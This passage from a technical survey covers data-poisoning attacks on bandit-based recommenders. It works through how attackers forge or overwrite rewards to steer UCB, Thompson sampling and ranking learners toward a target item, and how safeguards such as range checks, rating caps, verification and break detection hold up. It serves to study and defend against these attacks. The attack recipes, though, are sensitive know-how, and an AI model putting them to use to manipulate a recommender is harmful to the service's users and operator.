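The attack on ε-greedy requires by far the least manipulation of the three, although ε-greedy was harder to attack than UCB when measured by the total change to the played arm's rewards. The random rounds of ε-greedy still show the rivals up to 234 times in total, which the attacker has to tolerate. The figure also assumes the log contains no genuine records. For Thompson sampling and ε-greedy, these numbers are for known attacks, and an attack that needs less manipulation may exist.

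### Promoting the target during deployment

An attacker can also promote the target after launch by changing the rewards of played arms. *Observation-Free Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Xu, Bhuvesh and Abernethy, 2021) presents a three-phase attack of this kind with rewards in [0,1]. The attacker sets a false reward for every arm before the learner chooses and doesn't need to see the choice. The learner receives only the false reward of the arm it plays.

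1. For the first C₁ rounds, the attacker sets the rewards of all arms to 0, including the target's.
2. For the next C₂ rounds, he sets the target's reward to 1 and all other rewards to 0.
3. From then on he does nothing.

The first phase zeroes the target's rewards as well as its rivals' because the attacker can change only the reward of the arm being played. If he favoured the target from the start, UCB would soon stop playing the rivals and he could give them few zeros. While all arms look equally bad, UCB spreads its plays evenly, and each rival collects about C₁/K zeros. The second phase lifts the target's average back above its true mean μ. In the third phase, genuine rewards pull that average down towards μ, but by then the rivals have so many zeros that UCB rarely plays them.

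Xu and colleagues prove that promoting the target against UCB takes on the order of K log T/μ² corrupted rounds, and that UCB then plays other arms in a number of rounds of the same order, with probability at least 1 − 1/T. They count a round as corrupted if the attacker changed the reward of any arm, even one that the learner did not play. The bound for Thompson sampling is similar. For ε-greedy with a fixed exploration probability ε, the number of corrupted rounds is of order Tε/μ + K, ignoring logarithmic factors.

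One simulation ran for 50,000 rounds, with a mean reward of 0.9 for the best arm and 0.8 for the target. The attacker corrupted the first 100 rounds against UCB and Thompson sampling, and the first 300 against ε-greedy. UCB and Thompson sampling almost never played the best arm again, and ε-greedy played it only in rounds where it chose an arm at random. This was an easy case for the attacker because the target's mean was far from the bottom of the reward scale.

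The attacker needs to know the target's mean reward to set the length of the phases. If he doesn't know it, Xu and colleagues let him extend the first phase until he has estimated it from the genuine rewards, and the attack cost stays of the same order. As they describe it, though, this version uses the number of times the learner has played the target, so the attacker has to observe the learner.

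They also show that any learner that has sublinear regret and chooses arms using only averages and counts, in the usual way, is vulnerable on at least some bandit problems. Exp3 is not such a learner, and its guarantee covers any sequence of rewards fixed before the play. Ma and Zhou's attack on Exp3 gets around that guarantee because the attacker sees the play before setting the reward.

The promotion in the second phase is temporary, so in the long run the attack depends on the target's own mean, and its cost rises steeply as that mean approaches 0. For a target like *Glitter*, with ten arms and a million rounds, K log T/μ² is about 511,000, or half the horizon, before any constant factor. The formula is undefined at a mean of exactly 0. When Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared the two attacks on targets with means near 0, they left out the settings in which the older attack's cost was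 undefined or reached the horizon. In the hardest remaining setting, UCB still played some rivals under the older attack, but played only the target after launch under the warm-start attack.

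## Separating the effect of arm choice from the other differences

The any-arm attacker differs from the played-arm attacker of the older papers in four ways. The attacker in Zeng and colleagues (2025) adds records instead of overwriting them, acts occasionally instead of in every round, has to send valid rewards, and can write to any arm. Comparing the two published attacks therefore doesn't show how much the free choice of arm helps the attacker. In the running example, a single forged reward of −33.5 had as much effect as more than a hundred forged zeros, but that difference comes entirely from the requirement that rewards be valid.

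### Four attackers in a grid

Two of the differences concern which records an attacker can write. Crossing them gives four attackers, each of which matches a known attack.

| | Only the arm that the learner plays or shows | Any arm |
|---|---|---|
| Overwrite a genuine reward | The attacks of Jun and colleagues on incoming rewards | The attack of Liu and Shroff on a stored log |
| Add a false record | A fake visitor who reacts only to what the site shows him | The fake data injection of Zeng and colleagues (2025) |

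Cells in the same row differ only in the choice of arm, and cells in the same column differ only in how the attacker writes feedback. The published comparison is between the top-left and bottom-right cells, which differ in both.

### Overwriting a stored log

Liu and Shroff consider a learner that updates in batches, such as a news site that collects clicks all day and updates overnight. Their offline attacker has access to the log just before the update and can change the reward in any record, for any arm. He can't add records, so the number of records for each arm stays the same, and an arm the learner has never played has no rewards for him to change.

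The attacker looks for the changes with the smallest sum of squares that make the learner pick the target at its next choice with probability at least 1 − δ. The target must have the highest average by a small margin for ε-greedy, and the highest index for UCB. Both conditions are linear in the changes, so standard optimisation software can find the best ones. For Thompson sampling the exact probability is hard to handle, so Liu and Shroff impose a stricter condition, that the probabilities of each other arm's draw beating the target's must sum to less than δ.

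In the running example, if we ignore the other eight arms, the best plan against UCB lowers each of the rival's 56 rewards by about 0.139 and raises each of the target's 50 by about 0.155. Squaring penalises large changes, so the plan spreads the tampering over all 106 records. It relies on raising the target's rewards as much as on lowering the rival's, which is practical because the effect only has to last until the next choice.

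Liu and Shroff tested the attack in 1,000 simulated trials with five arms and a log of 1,000 rounds. The target arm's mean reward was 0, and the other arms' means were drawn at random between 0 and 1. Every attack succeeded. They measured the size of the changes and of the original rewards by the square root of the sum of squares. The ratio of changes to rewards was under 10% for ε-greedy, 5% for Thompson sampling and 2% for UCB. The optimisation does not constrain the changed rewards to a valid range.

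*Data Poisoning Attacks in Contextual Bandits* (Ma, Jun and colleagues, 2018) describes an earlier attack of this type on learners that also use features of the visitor. The attacker picks an arm and a visitor profile, then slightly alters logged rewards so that the learner shows that arm to visitors with that profile.

If the learner updates overnight, changing its next choice can affect the whole next day, because its rule stays fixed until the following update. After that, genuine rewards move the averages back, and the attacker has to attack again. An attacker with the same access could make larger changes that last.

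### An overwritten play and an injected record

When rewards must be valid, changing the played arm's reward can have the same effect on UCB as injecting fabricated feedback. Suppose UCB plays the rival, and a played-arm attacker changes the visitor's reward to 0. This leaves the same average, count and round number as an injected zero. UCB uses only these values, so its later choices can't depend on which attack happened.

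Both attackers therefore need the same number of zeros to guarantee that UCB doesn't play the rival. Suppose the service has just added a video, which has one genuine record of 0.8. With 13 forged zeros, UCB might return to it as early as round 550,000, but with 14 it can't return within a million rounds unless the target's average falls further than the error bound allows. For the rival with 56 genuine records, the number is 115. These figures, and the others for the running example below, are calculated from the UCB index rather than taken from a paper. The calculations use a target with 50 records averaging 0.5 and leave out the other eight arms.

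The any-arm attacker can add his 14 or 115 zeros between two visits. The played-arm attacker can add a zero only when the service shows the rival to a real visitor, so he needs up to 14 or 115 real showings per rival. For nine rivals, that is at most about a thousand showings, or 0.1% of the horizon, which is too few to weaken the attack much.

The played-arm attacker may well need fewer than 115 forged zeros, because that figure allows for the target's average dropping to 0.349. If the average stays at 0.5, UCB stops returning to the rival once the rival has 58 zeros, and to the new video once it has seven. The played-arm attacker forges a zero only when UCB returns, so 115 is the most he will need. An any-arm attacker who monitored UCB could forge just as few by adding zeros shortly before each return. He needs the full 115 only if he wants to forge them all at once.

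### What the choice of arm adds

The any-arm attacker can leave after his batch of 115, but the ordinary played-arm attacker has to wait for UCB to return to the rival. After the first thirty zeros, UCB switches to the target, then tries the rival again after only five showings. It returns less often as the zeros accumulate. If the target's average stays at 0.5, the last of the 58 zeros comes only after round 900,000, and the attacker has to be ready until then.

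This is easy for an intruder who controls the reward channel in every round, but hard for a fake visitor, who can't know which visitor will see the rival next. If a genuine visitor watches 80% of the rival the first time it returns, its average rises by more than its exploration bonus falls. UCB then shows it again, and the next genuine visitor raises the average further. The fake visitor can come back and start over, but for every ten such viewers he missed, he needs six more zeros just to bring their combined average down to 0.5.

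He could instead fake a fixed share of all visits. The rival's average would then drift towards 0.8 times the share of genuine visits, which is below 0.5 only if more than 37.5% of visits are fake. Over a million rounds, that is more than 375,000 fake visits, compared with 115 injected records.

The fake visitor can do this with less effort if he briefly has the site to himself. He can start as Xu and colleagues' attack does, by immediately closing every video the service shows. By the time the rival has its 115 zeros, the target has received 52. He then watches the target to the end 52 times, which restores its average to 0.5. After these 219 visits he can leave, and the rival is as far behind as after 115 injected zeros. But if one genuine visitor arrives for each fake one, the rival's average can't fall below 0.4, and he can't achieve the guarantee.

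The table compares the attackers on the rival with 56 genuine records. Each wants to keep UCB away from it until round one million.

| Attacker | Forged records | Genuine visitors who see the rival | When he can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwrites the played arm with any number | 1 | 1 | At once |
| Overwrites the played arm with valid rewards | At most 115 | At most 115 | Late in the horizon |
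| Overwrites any reward in the log with valid rewards | 43 | None | At once |
| Adds valid records for the arm on display, with no other visitors | 219 | None | After 219 visits |
| Adds valid records for any arm | 115 | None | At once |

The attacker on the log needs 43 zeros because each one also removes a genuine 0.8 from the rival's history. Injected zeros and zeros that overwrite new plays have to outweigh all 56 genuine rewards. Erasing old feedback therefore cuts the number of forgeries by more than half in this example. Choosing the arm cuts the number by about half for a fake visitor when no one else is using the site, and by far more if genuine visitors keep arriving. For an intruder who controls every round, choosing the arm avoids a few real showings and the need to stay.

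The choice of arm would matter more for a learner that rarely plays the rival but has a long genuine history for it. A played-arm attacker can't affect that history until the learner plays the rival again, whereas an any-arm attacker can add zeros to it while the learner plays other arms. He can also fabricate feedback for a video that the service lists but has never shown, so that the learner's first data on it are false.

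### Can a played-arm attacker copy the injection attacks?

Zeng and colleagues (2025) concede part of this equivalence. They note that an attacker can carry out the idea behind their single-batch attack by waiting until the learner plays the rival and then changing the reward by a large enough amount. They argue that this doesn't carry over directly to their small-batch attack, because each batch changes the counts and indices, so the learner may return to the rival before the attacker has finished. An attacker who can change only the played arm's reward also can't follow his own schedule.

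The concession holds for a single play only if the attacker can use invalid rewards, because a "sufficiently large" change means a reward such as −33.5. With valid rewards, he can reach the same result as the batch over many plays, provided he controls every one of them.

The objection about small batches is correct, but it matters little for an attacker who overwrites every reward. When the learner returns to the arm early, an injector is harmed because a genuine reward gets through, whereas this attacker can forge another zero. He also doesn't need a schedule to avoid large batches after the beginning, since UCB spreads out his forgeries. In the case with 58 zeros, the first 30 are consecutive, and the other 28 are scattered over the rest of the horizon. An injector could disguise the initial run better.

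### Played-arm attacks with valid clicks

An existing attack supports the equivalence for rewards that can only be 0 or 1. *Adversarial Attacks on Online Learning to Rank with Click Feedback* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) first considers an ordinary bandit that shows one item and records whether the visitor clicks. The attacker sees the item and whether it was clicked, and can only change a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0.

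The formula of Jun and colleagues fails here in two ways. It may require subtracting 0.3 from a click, although the attacker can only delete the click or leave it. Always deleting would remove more reward than the formula requires, and never deleting might let the rival recover. The formula may also require subtracting more than 1, which is impossible.

Zuo and colleagues solve this by having the attacker fall back on an older goal when he can't meet the current one. He uses his current estimate of the target to compute how low the rival's average should be. If he can get the average that low by deleting at most one click, he does so and stores the estimate. Otherwise, he uses the goal based on the last estimate he stored. They prove by induction that he can always meet this older goal with a valid value.

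With probability at least 1 − δ, UCB then plays each rival at most

1 + (3/Δ₀²) · log T

times, where Δ₀ is again the margin that the attacker chooses. For Δ₀ = 0.25, that is 664 plays over a million rounds, or just under 6,000 for nine rivals. The total change grows like log T in the long run, as it does with unlimited rewards, though it can be larger at a given horizon.

The theorem sets no explicit lower limit on the target's mean, but Δ₀ can't exceed that mean because average clicks can't fall below 0. For *Glitter*, the bound would therefore allow nine rivals more plays than the horizon contains, which is consistent with the failure of clipped suppression.

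When the target has a reasonable mean, an attacker limited to valid rewards can still take over UCB without any choice of arm.

### Raising the target through its own plays

For unpopular targets, the any-arm attacker of Zeng and colleagues (2026) also promotes the target, and the number of records he forges grows as T^(2/3), up to a logarithmic factor. Could a played-arm attacker match this rate if he also promoted the target?

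None of the papers settles the question. The lower bound of Zeng and colleagues (2026) covers only attacks on the log before deployment, and their clipped attacker never raises the target's rewards. Xu and colleagues promote the target with valid rewards during deployment, but their attack cost depends on the target's mean. According to Zeng and colleagues (2026), this cost is at least of order T^(2/3) once the mean is within about (K log T/T)^(1/3) of the bottom of the scale, and it stops being sublinear when the distance is about √(K log T/T). With ten arms and a million rounds, these distances are roughly 0.05 and 0.01, ignoring constant factors.

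A short calculation suggests that the answer is yes for UCB. It uses the example from the warm-start attack, in which almost nobody likes the target. The attacker sets every reward from a rival arm to 0. When the learner plays the target, the attacker changes a 0 to a 1 whenever the target's average would otherwise fall below a threshold ρ.

Each rival then gets at most about 9σ² log T/ρ² plays, as many as the records it needed in the warm-start attack, and the false likes take up at most a share ρ of the rounds. The formula for the warm-start attack therefore also bounds the number of forged rewards here. The best threshold is again 0.082, and the attacker forges at most about 124,000 rewards over a million rounds.

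About 41,000 real visitors see a rival under this attack, whereas none do after launch under the warm-start attack. Those visitors make up 4% of the horizon, and that share shrinks as the horizon grows, so this attack still succeeds by the usual criterion. If the attacker starts by giving zeros to every arm, as Xu and colleagues do, he could finish the attack within about the first 130,000 rounds.

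This sketch covers one learner and assumes an attacker who can overwrite every reward while he is active. It doesn't show whether he could do better than T^(2/3). It does suggest that the clipped attacker in the *Glitter* test failed because he didn't promote the target, not because he was confined to the played arm.

### Ranked lists

Many services show a ranked list instead of a single item, so an attacker can tamper with the feedback for several arms in each round. For example, the learner might pick ten films out of 100, rank them and record the clicks. In the *position-based model*, the visitor looks at each position with a fixed probability that falls further down the list, and may click several items. In the *cascade model*, the visitor reads from the top and stops at the first appealing item.

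Zuo and colleagues let the attacker change the click on any item in the list. Since other items must fill the remaining places, the attacker randomly chooses some companions for the target and lowers the clicks only on items outside this group. Against UCB learners for both models, the target appears in T − o(T) rounds and the total change grows like log T. In the position-based model, the bound on this change is inversely proportional to the square of the probability that the visitor looks at the last place. If the visitor looks there half the time, the bound is four times as high as if the visitor always looked there.

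In the cascade model, one forgery can affect several arms at once, which an injected record for a single arm can't do. If the attacker moves a click from the second item to the next member of his group, say in fifth place, the learner treats the visitor as having read down to the fifth item. It records a 0 for the second, third and fourth items and a 1 for the fifth.

Zuo and colleagues tested the position-based attack over 100,000 rounds, with lists of eight out of 16 simulated items and lists of ten out of 100 films from MovieLens. An attack that deleted every click except those on the target failed, even though its attack cost grew in proportion to the number of rounds. An attack that left clicks on the target and its companions alone and deleted all others did about as well as the full attack, but the full attack's cost was 50% lower with the simulated items and 40% lower with the films.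 Zuo and colleagues also describe an attack for when the attacker doesn't know the learner's algorithm, which randomly deletes clicks on items outside the group of target and companions, just often enough to make those items look worse than the group.

These attackers still overwrite genuine clicks, whereas *Observation-Free Attacks on Online Learning to Rank* (Chattopadhyay, Karamchandani and Moharir, 2025) studies a group of ordinary users who respond only to the lists they receive and never see anyone else's clicks. Their attack belongs in the same cell of the grid as the fake visitor, and it adapts the three phases of Xu and colleagues to lists. The group first clicks nothing, then clicks only the items it wants to promote, and then stops. In the cascade model, it promotes one item at a time.

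The number of manipulated rounds grows only like log T, and with high probability the promoted items appear in all but about log T rounds. In tests with ten films, lists of three and 500,000 rounds, the group had to manipulate 11,265 rounds in the cascade model and 12,811 in the position-based model, both under 3% of the total. Chattopadhyay and colleagues also tried a simpler plan in the cascade model, in which the group clicks the promoted items from the start, for the same number of rounds. It did no lasting damage, probably because a visitor who clicks near the top never reaches the items below, so those items collect too few zeros.

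The group does this without choosing which items it sees, but it has to supply every visitor during the first two phases. That might be possible on a new site with little traffic, but on a busy one genuine clicks would arrive in between, and the theorem doesn't cover that case. The attack also takes more rounds when the promoted items are unattractive. By the formulas of Chattopadhyay and colleagues, the first phase takes up about nine tenths of the 11,265 rounds. Its length is inversely proportional to the square of a parameter that must be lower than the attractiveness of every item the group promotes. If that parameter were a fifth as large, the first phase alone would take up about half of the 500,000 rounds.

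## Choosing safeguards and testing them

A learner should reject every reward outside its scale. This check takes almost no computation, and it blocks the reward of −33.5 that a played-arm attacker could use to drive UCB away from the rival with a single forgery. It doesn't block zeros, and in the running example 115 zeros are enough to keep UCB away from the rival for a million rounds. Further safeguards have to limit who can send zeros, for which arms, and how many. The calculations for the running example below use the UCB index and the error bound β, and do not come from any paper.

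### Counting only feedback on recorded displays

If the service counts a rating only when it matches a recorded display, an attacker who could fabricate feedback for any arm must instead pose as a visitor and rate the arm he is shown. In the running example, he then needs either 219 uninterrupted visits or more than 37.5% of all visits, instead of 115 injected ratings of zero.

Each display should allow only one rating and should expire soon. If a visitor could rate the same display repeatedly, he could submit all 115 zeros from a single display of the rival. If displays never expired, he could collect many displays of the rival and submit all the ratings at once.

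The operator loses genuine ratings from people who found an item some other way, which hurts most for new items. The rule also doesn't protect against an intruder in the reward pipeline or a tampered log imported before launch. A fake visitor can still take advantage of an hour with few visits, so the learner could wait to update until a batch contains visits from many established accounts.

### Limiting records per arm and per account

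Sites that want to keep an open rating form can limit how many ratings each account submits. If each account can rate each arm only once, the attacker needs at least 115 accounts for the rival in the running example. He can reuse those accounts for the other eight rivals, so he needs fewer accounts than forged records. A cap of three ratings per account across all arms would triple the number of accounts he needs for nine rivals.

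A limit on outside ratings for each arm works however many accounts the attacker has. Suppose the service counts at most one outside rating of an arm for every four ratings tied to a display of that arm. If the attacker fills the rival's allowance with zeros, its average falls from 0.8 to 0.64. If he also fills the target's allowance with perfect scores, its average rises from 0.5 to 0.6, still below the rival's. With one outside rating for every three, the rival's average would fall to 0.6 and the target's would rise to 0.625, so the target would win.

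In general, on a scale from 0 to 1, the attacker can't make an arm look best if its true mean trails the best arm's by more than the permitted ratio. A ratio of 1:20 would limit the lasting loss to about 0.05 per visit. This holds only if the ratings tied to displays are genuine. However, the learner also ignores many honest outside ratings, including all those for items it has never shown.

A service should limit low scores more strictly than high ones. Liu and Lai cite work by Feng and colleagues (2020) in which each arm can manipulate its own reward to attract more plays. UCB, Thompson sampling and ε-greedy coped fairly well, and their regret grew at most logarithmically with the number of rounds or linearly with the total amount of manipulation. In the running example, an attacker who can only praise the target needs 1.5 perfect scores for every genuine play to hold the target's average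 at 0.8. A service that gives less weight to low scores from new accounts forces the attacker to rely on this method, which takes many fake scores, but the service will also react more slowly to honest complaints.

An imported log needs a cap too. In the example where almost nobody likes the target, the attacker added more than 120,000 records before launch. If the service loads at most 1,000 records per arm, even an entirely forged log keeps UCB on the target for only about 8,900 visits. The service loses little precision under this cap, because the average of 1,000 genuine likes and dislikes already has a standard error of at most 0.016. However, the cap does not prevent the attack when half the visitors like the target, since about 130 forged zeros per rival can then be enough. Zeng and colleagues (2026) leave to future work how well discounting, filtering or auditing the log would protect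 a learner.

A filter that looks for batches of identical zeros forces an attacker to forge more records but doesn't prevent the attack. Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out that the attacker can vary the forged ratings as long as their average is low enough. If they average 0.1 instead of 0, the attacker needs about 340 records for the rival instead of 170.

### Checking a sample of records

The operator can also check some records against independent evidence, such as a payment, a delivery or the original viewing log. Rangi and colleagues (2022) proposed limited data verification of this kind as a defence for bandits. Unlike a limit on accounts, this check also detects rewards that an intruder has overwritten.

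The operator should sample records by arm, especially from arms that the learner has stopped playing. After the single-batch attack in the running example, about 1,530 of the million records are forged, so a random sample of 100 would include a forgery only 14% of the time. But about 170 of the rival's 226 records are forged, so drawing ten records from each arm, also 100 in total, would almost certainly reveal the attack.

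The checks have to establish that the opinion was genuine, which is harder than establishing that the event took place, because a paid reviewer may really have bought the product. Filtering out suspicious users instead of suspicious records has a similar limit. In the running example, viewers of the same video mostly stop at about the same point, so a single zero for the rival is already strange. On a service that records only likes, a fifth of honest visitors would give the rival a zero, so the operator would need many ratings from one account to tell whether it is honest.

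### Learners that tolerate corruption

Most bandit learners designed to be robust defend against a weaker adversary than the played-arm attacker. In the model of Lykouris and colleagues (2018), which Gupta and colleagues (2019) also use, each round has a table with one reward per arm. The adversary can change any entry, but only before the learner chooses an arm. The learner then sees only the entry for the arm it plays. The total corruption is the sum of the largest change in each round. Wang and colleagues report that Gupta and colleagues' learner doesn't need to know the total corruption in advance, and that its regret grows only in proportion to that total.

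An adversary who can set every arm's reward affects the learner only through the arms it plays, unlike an attacker who can fabricate feedback for any arm. If the learner plays the rival arm with probability 0.02, falsifying that arm's reward in 100 rounds adds about two false records to the learner's history, whereas an attacker who injects records directly can add all 100. Choosing arms at random therefore protects the learner from falsified rewards but not from injected records. The guarantees don't cover records that didn't come from the learner's own plays, and none of the works cited here proves a regret bound for them.

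Random choice doesn't protect against a played-arm attacker either, because he sees the play before he acts. Wang and colleagues propose learners that defend against this attacker. Given a limit C on the total change to rewards, the learner can allow for the worst case by widening the error margin of an arm with N records by C/N. It plays all remaining arms in turn and drops one only when its average trails the leader's by more than twice the widened margin. The attack then adds regret of order KC, and no learner can improve on that order.

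The allowance makes this learner play worse arms for longer, even when nobody attacks. Suppose there are ten arms, a million rounds and δ = 0.05, and one arm is 0.3 worse than the best. The learner has to play that arm about 880 times before dropping it if C is 0, and about 13,700 times if C is 1,530.

The same allowance might work for injected records. If F of an arm's N records are false, they can move its average by at most F/N on a scale from 0 to 1, so widening the margin by F/N should keep the true mean inside it. This is a short calculation, not a published theorem. The operator would still need a reliable limit on the number of forgeries, which the limits on outside ratings could supply.

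If the learner doesn't know the budget, the best bound of this additive form that Wang and colleagues prove is of order √(KT) + KC², ignoring logarithmic factors. With ten arms and a million rounds, the second term exceeds the horizon once C reaches about 316, so the bound gives no useful guarantee against attacks as large as those in the running example. They also adapt an earlier result to show that if a learner has regret R when nobody attacks, an attacker with a budget of order R can make its regret grow linearly. An attacker therefore needs a smaller budget against a learner with lower regret in normal operation. Switching to a learner such as Exp3 doesn't avoid this problem, as Ma and Zhou showed for every learner with sublinear regret.

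Liu and Lai's learner, MOUCB, defends against an attacker who swaps the arm instead of changing the reward. It adjusts the UCB index for the largest error that a given number of swaps could cause, and its regret is on the order of the larger of that number and log T. It also needs a trustworthy limit on the number of swaps in advance.

### Playing every arm regularly

Sublinear regret is impossible against an attacker who sees each play, so Zuo (2020), in *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses*, sets a weaker goal. Whenever the attack budget is sublinear, the learner should collect at least a share 1 − ε of the best possible reward, minus a sublinear amount. The "smoothed myopic response" is ε-greedy with a constant exploration rate. The learner plays each arm other than the current leader with probability ρ = ε/K, and the leader the rest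 of the time.

The protection works by diluting the attacker's changes with more plays of the attacked arm. Zuo tested it on two arms with means of 0.5 and 0.2 over 100,000 rounds, against an attacker who changed 1,000 of the better arm's rewards from 1 to 0. A total change of 1,000 lowers the average of N rewards by 1,000/N, so the better arm regains its lead after about 3,300 plays. That takes roughly 33,000 rounds with ρ = 0.1 but would take about 333,000 with ρ = 0.01, which is longer than the test.

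The learner gives up some reward for this protection in every round, with or without an attack. In the running example with ρ = 0.01, it would play arms other than the leader in 9% of all rounds. If those arms all had a mean of 0.5, the service would lose 27,000 fully watched videos over a million rounds, and the loss would grow in proportion to the horizon. The attacks described earlier lose the service close to 300,000, so a service that expects an attack may accept the smaller loss. With this protection, an any-arm attacker needs the roughly 17,700 zeros calculated earlier to suppress the rival.

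Zuo's second defence, the "quantal response", picks each arm with a probability that rises exponentially with the ratio of its average reward to the leader's. It wastes fewer plays on arms with low averages. But an arm whose average is low because of forged zeros also gets very few plays, so recovery can take a very long time. Zuo proves the guarantee only for sufficiently long horizons.

### Genuine ratings that nobody asked for

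Genuine feedback from outside the learner's own plays dilutes forgeries without any loss from bad recommendations. The attacks of Zeng and colleagues (2025) assume that there is no such feedback. If a rival may receive up to Q outside ratings, the attacker's forged zeros must outweigh Q more genuine records. In the running example, the cautious estimates of the two averages are 0.944 for the rival and 0.349 for the target, so by the formula for suppression-bounded learners, each outside rating requires (0.944 − 0.349)/0.349, or about 1.7, more forged records. A thousand such ratings therefore require about 1,700 more zeros for this rival. If outside ratings arrive in proportion to traffic, the number of forged records needed may also grow in proportion to traffic, in which case it is no longer sublinear.

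The figure of 1.7 applies when the attacker needs a guarantee. An attacker who keeps watching and only wants to hold the rival's average at the target's 0.5 needs 0.6 zeros for each genuine 0.8. An attacker who works on the log and can't return later may need far more. With the threshold of 0.082 from the earlier example, he has to prepare about 11 zeros in advance for every extra rating that might be perfect.

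An open rating form is a poor way to get this benefit because it brings in forgeries along with genuine ratings. The operator could instead ask verified customers to rate items they bought earlier, including ones the learner no longer recommends.

### Looking for breaks in an arm's record

*Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2024) proposes a test for altered rewards. Each time an arm gains a record, the learner computes the range from μ̂ − β(N) to μ̂ + β(N). The learner raises an alarm if any arm's ranges have no point in common. β is chosen so that the probability of a false alarm over the whole run is at most δ.

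The test was designed for overwritten rewards, but it can also detect injected ones. In the running example, the rival's range before round 500 is 0.728 to 0.872. If the rival's average has been 0.8 throughout, the twelfth forged zero triggers the alarm, while the target needs thirty to overtake the rival. The result depends heavily on how much rewards vary. On a service that records likes, with σ = 0.5 and the same averages and counts, about 20 zeros put the rival behind the target for the moment, but the alarm comes only after 139.

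In simulations with 10 or 30 arms and σ = 0.1, the test detected the UCB attack of Jun and colleagues with high probability. But it compares an arm's later records with its earlier ones, so it can miss attacks that start early. If an attacker lowers every reward of an arm by the same amount from the first play, there is no change to detect. Wang, Wang and Wang use this idea in a stealthy attack that works against UCB and ε-greedy if the first reward of the first arm played exceeds the target's mean by less than β(1), which is 0.36 in the running example. The rival's lead is only 0.3, so a typical first reward would allow the attack. However, the published attack would have to lower the other rivals' first rewards to −0.64 or below in this example, so a range check would stop it.

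An any-arm attacker can evade the test more simply by sending 11 zeros for a video that the service has never shown. The zeros agree with each other, and UCB won't show the video within a million rounds, so the test has no genuine rewards to compare them with. Regular exploration would expose the fabricated zeros. If the learner plays each arm in 1% of rounds, it would take about 600 rounds to collect the six genuine rewards of 0.8 needed to trigger the alarm.

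An alarm doesn't show which records are false. Wang, Wang and Wang mention restarting the estimates as one possible response but leave the choice open. Automatic restarts could help an attacker who only wants to disrupt the service, since a dozen zero rewards would erase an arm's history. The limit on false alarms holds only if tastes don't change, so a service with seasonal items should expect more false alarms.

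### A test on the operator's own learner

In published results, the amount of corruption an attack needs depends on the reward noise σ, the existing history and the target arm's mean reward, so an operator should simulate attacks on his own learner. The simulation should use the learner's real update schedule, filters and starting log. The operator can estimate each arm's reward distribution from records he has verified and draw simulated visitors' rewards from it. Replaying old visits isn't enough, because the log has no rewards for the arms that the learner didn't play on each visit.

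| Attacker | What he may write | Timing to vary |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder | Valid rewards in place of genuine ones, for played arms only | From launch, or after the rivals have a long history |
| Fake visitor | Valid rewards for the arm on display, in his own visits only | One burst, or a fixed share of all visits |
| Any-arm attacker | New valid records for any arm | One batch, small batches or random times |
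| Attacker on the log | New valid records for any arm, before launch only | Plans for the true horizon, or for one that is too short |

All four should get the same number of forged records, not the same total change to rewards, and the operator should repeat the test for several budgets. Each attacker should also be allowed to promote the target, since an attacker who only suppresses rivals can fail for that reason alone. For each budget, the operator should keep the worst result over all timings. Zeng and colleagues (2025) found that a random-timing attack failed with as many forged records as their successful attack, so testing only random timing would have made the learner look safe.

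The operator needs to test every safeguard without an attack to see how much it reduces performance in normal operation. When testing with an attack, the operator should report how many real visitors saw each rival as well as the target's share of plays, and separate visits before the first forgery from those after it. In the MovieLens experiment of Zeng and colleagues (2025), the attacker waited until each of the nine rivals had 346 records. That took 3,114 rounds, nearly all of the about 3,200 that didn't go to the target. UCB never played a rival again after the attacker first injected fake feedback for it, so the target's 99.68% share of plays mostly reflects how long the attacker waited.

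Several signs suggest that a test is misleading:

- The forged rewards lie outside the range that the real system accepts. The attack then looks cheaper than it is.
- The target's share includes forged records. Zeng and colleagues (2026) avoid this by reporting the share of rounds after launch separately from the share that includes the log.
- The count of target plays stops at the first alarm. Wang, Wang and Wang count this way and note that the learner need not stop there. Unless the operator has decided what happens after an alarm, such a count makes detection look like recovery.
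- The attacker doesn't know about the safeguard. He should be able to mix his scores, spread them over accounts and start before the first genuine record.
- Only the average over runs appears. A target share of 50% can mean that the attack took half of the visits every time, or that it took over completely in every second run.
- The test ends before a suppressed rival could return. A short run can't distinguish the effect of thirty zeros from that of 115.
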